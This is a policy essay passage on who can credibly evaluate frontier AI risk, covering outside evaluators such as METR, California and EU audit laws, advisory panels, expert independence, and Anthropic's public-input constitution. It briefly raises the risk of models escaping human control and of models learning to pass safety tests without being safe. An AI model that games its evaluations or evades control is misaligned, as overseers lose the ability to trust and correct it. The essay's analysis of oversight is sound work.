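Independent evaluators are of little use without the skill to evaluate. Ajeya Cotra doubts that this skill yet exists for the most important question, whether a model might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. Companies report how well their models behave on tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

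She concludes that companies should publish the evidence so that many people can work on the methods. If she is right, the redactions do more damage than McCandlish acknowledges. Some secrecy is tolerable in a settled science, because readers who can't see the data can still judge the method, but here the method is also in doubt.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how difficult outside evaluation is in practice. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator who relies on AI models to study AI models may also share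 some of the blind spots of the models' developers.

Evaluators look much like developers on the track-record test. They get almost no feedback on whether a company's models carry a low risk of catastrophe, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. METR's criticism of the staff survey is easier for outsiders to trust because it rests on ordinary knowledge of statistics and on an experiment METR had done.

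Outside evaluators do better on Raz's service test. A legislator who wanted to know in August how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would have got closer to the truth by relying on METR than on the company's public report. But she would be relying on METR for a fact. METR found that the risk was "low", and she would still have to decide whether her voters should have to bear a low risk of catastrophe, which METR has no special knowledge of.

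### Audits required by law

In the strict sense, an auditor checks a company against a standard that someone else has written. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year to do this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The law that replaced it lets developers write their own frameworks, so a company could pass an audit against its framework even if the framework was bad.

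Under the original version of SB 813, a bill put before the California Senate in 2025, the attorney general would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers who met them. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer could use it as a defence if someone sued over harm its model had caused. Supporters of this approach argue that private specialists can update a standard much faster than a legislature can.

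Developers might choose whichever certifier is most lenient. Suppose one organisation certifies 60% of applicants and another 95%, and both certificates give the same protection in court. Most developers would go to the second, and the first would have to relax its standards or close. Credit-rating agencies faced similar pressure to relax their standards before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and could take their business elsewhere. The attorney general could prevent this by withdrawing licences from lax certifiers, but would need expert staff to identify which certifiers were lax.

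AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. This would help a little with the identification test, because a register shows who claims to be an auditor and whether anyone has complained, but it doesn't show who is competent.

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for auditors of the largest online platforms, which must pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Under similar rules for AI, an evaluator that had just helped a developer design its safety tests could not audit those tests. The platform still picks the auditor, so these rules would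 not have satisfied the researchers in Gujarat.

### Panels that advise governments

Governments have also set up panels that review the evidence on AI without examining any particular company. The largest, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the *International AI Safety Report*. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 contributors, and thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to advise them. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations. According to the report, some experts think it implausible that humans could lose control of AI, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

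Some readers find this frustrating, but it is close to Richard Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Writing such a report still requires value judgements about which risks get a chapter and how much evidence deserves a mention. Readers can at least see those choices in the text, whereas they cannot see most of the evidence behind METR's November report.

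The United Nations took more care in choosing its panel. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with forty members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied in an open call. The secretary-general proposed forty of them, with no more than two from the same country or institution. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

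The limit of two per country makes the panel a little less expert. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so a panel chosen only for knowledge of those models would have far more Americans and Chinese on it. But people in Kenya or Brazil have to live with those models too, and could reasonably doubt that a panel of Californians would notice the problems that matter to them. The limit makes the panel much easier for them to accept, and Estlund's test supports giving up a little expertise for that kind of acceptance.

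The American objection is weaker because the panel cannot decide anything. The panel has to write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", for a meeting of governments that was due to take place for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. Governments that dislike the report can ignore it. The objection makes more sense as a worry about the future, since expert bodies tend to expand their mandates.

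The EU's scientific panel has a little more power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission appoints up to sixty experts who must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a formal alert. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model, and eventually restrict it or order its withdrawal. The experts cannot take any of these steps themselves, and the Commission decides whether to act on their alert.

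Critics who call the European system technocratic have a stronger case against its standards bodies. The AI Act sets broad requirements, on matters like accuracy and bias, for high-risk systems such as programs that screen job applicants. It leaves the details to technical committees of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. If a company follows the committees' standards once the Commission has accepted them, the law presumes that it complies. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that these committees would make the real rules.

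Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. A statistician can measure that gap and say how certain the figures are. Whether four percentage points is too many is a question about fairness, and a committee of engineers that writes a limit into a European standard decides that question across Europe. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the members of the committee writing Europe's AI standards worked for companies or consultancies.

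Defenders of the system reply that elected politicians wrote the Act, asked for the standards and can reject them. The European Parliament or any member state can formally object to a standard, and the Commission can write its own rules if the committees fail. Companies may also ignore the standard and prove another way that they comply. This is a reasonable defence of the system's design, similar to the one made for central banks. It is weaker in practice, because "appropriate" accuracy is a much vaguer goal than 2% inflation, and few members of the Parliament are likely to read a technical standard closely enough to notice a decision about fairness in it.

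### Who counts as an expert

In each of these arrangements, somebody has to decide who the experts are. Governments have often chosen people who run companies. In April 2024 the American Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on protecting infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Thirteen of its 22 members ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Only one, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, was there mainly as a university scientist. The others were mostly public officials and leaders of civil-rights and policy groups. The executives knew things the department needed to know, such as what their models could do, but most of them would have been reporting on their own products or their suppliers' products.

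Outside evaluators are not fully separate from AI companies, because people move between them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. The British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, had worked at Apollo before joining the company. People who have trained frontier models are often the best at examining them, so barring evaluators from hiring them would leave evaluators less skilled. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year is a bigger worry than one who has already left. A waiting period before evaluators could join a developer would help, but it would also make evaluation jobs less attractive to people who can earn much more elsewhere.

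Where experts work seems to affect what they think. In a survey published in 2025, Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States how much confidence they had in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Of those at universities, 60% had little or none, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This may be because companies persuade their employees, or because sceptics stay at universities. In either case, an official who consulted only company experts would hear a more optimistic view.

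In the same survey, 59% of the public had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Among experts, the figures were 55% and 53%. A Gallup survey published that year found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

The last figure may not amount to a mandate for evaluators like METR, because respondents probably imagined experts whom the companies had not chosen and whose access the companies could not withdraw. The interest test depends on whether respondents would give the same answer after learning how the arrangements work. Many of them might, since METR has criticised its hosts several times, but fewer might trust an evaluator that reports mainly to the developer's own researchers.

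### Asking the public

If people outside the companies have a right to a say, a developer could also ask them directly. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a list of principles, which it calls a constitution, that its own staff originally wrote. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative of the country, what the principles should be.

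The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first few statements, and the participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped participants who voted similarly, so that the organisers could look for statements that every group supported, not just the majority. The participants agreed on most things. The organisers left out statements that divided the groups, including one saying that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first.

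Anthropic turned the popular statements into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared it with a model trained on the company's own principles. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The two models did about equally well on mathematics and language tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion.

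These findings weaken one common argument for leaving such choices to experts, that ordinary people would produce something incoherent or unusable. Laypeople seem able to choose a model's values, at least when engineers turn their choices into a working model. But the experiment was small, and all the participants were Americans, though people all over the world use Claude. They were not quite a cross-section of the country either, because the organisers screened out people who knew too little about AI to take part easily.

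Anthropic's researchers had a good deal of influence over the result. They chose the website, removed statements they considered irrelevant or hateful, merged similar ones, and reworded the rest so they could train a model on them. They also decided how much agreement a statement needed to be included. Someone had to make these choices, and the researchers published theirs, which lets other people criticise them. But a different threshold or way of merging statements could have produced a different constitution, and the participants had no vote on the final text.

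The participants in Anthropic's exercise also had no vote on whether anyone would use the result. They advised a company, while the residents on the Cambridge board advised a city council that voters could remove. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer constitution, which its own staff had mostly written.
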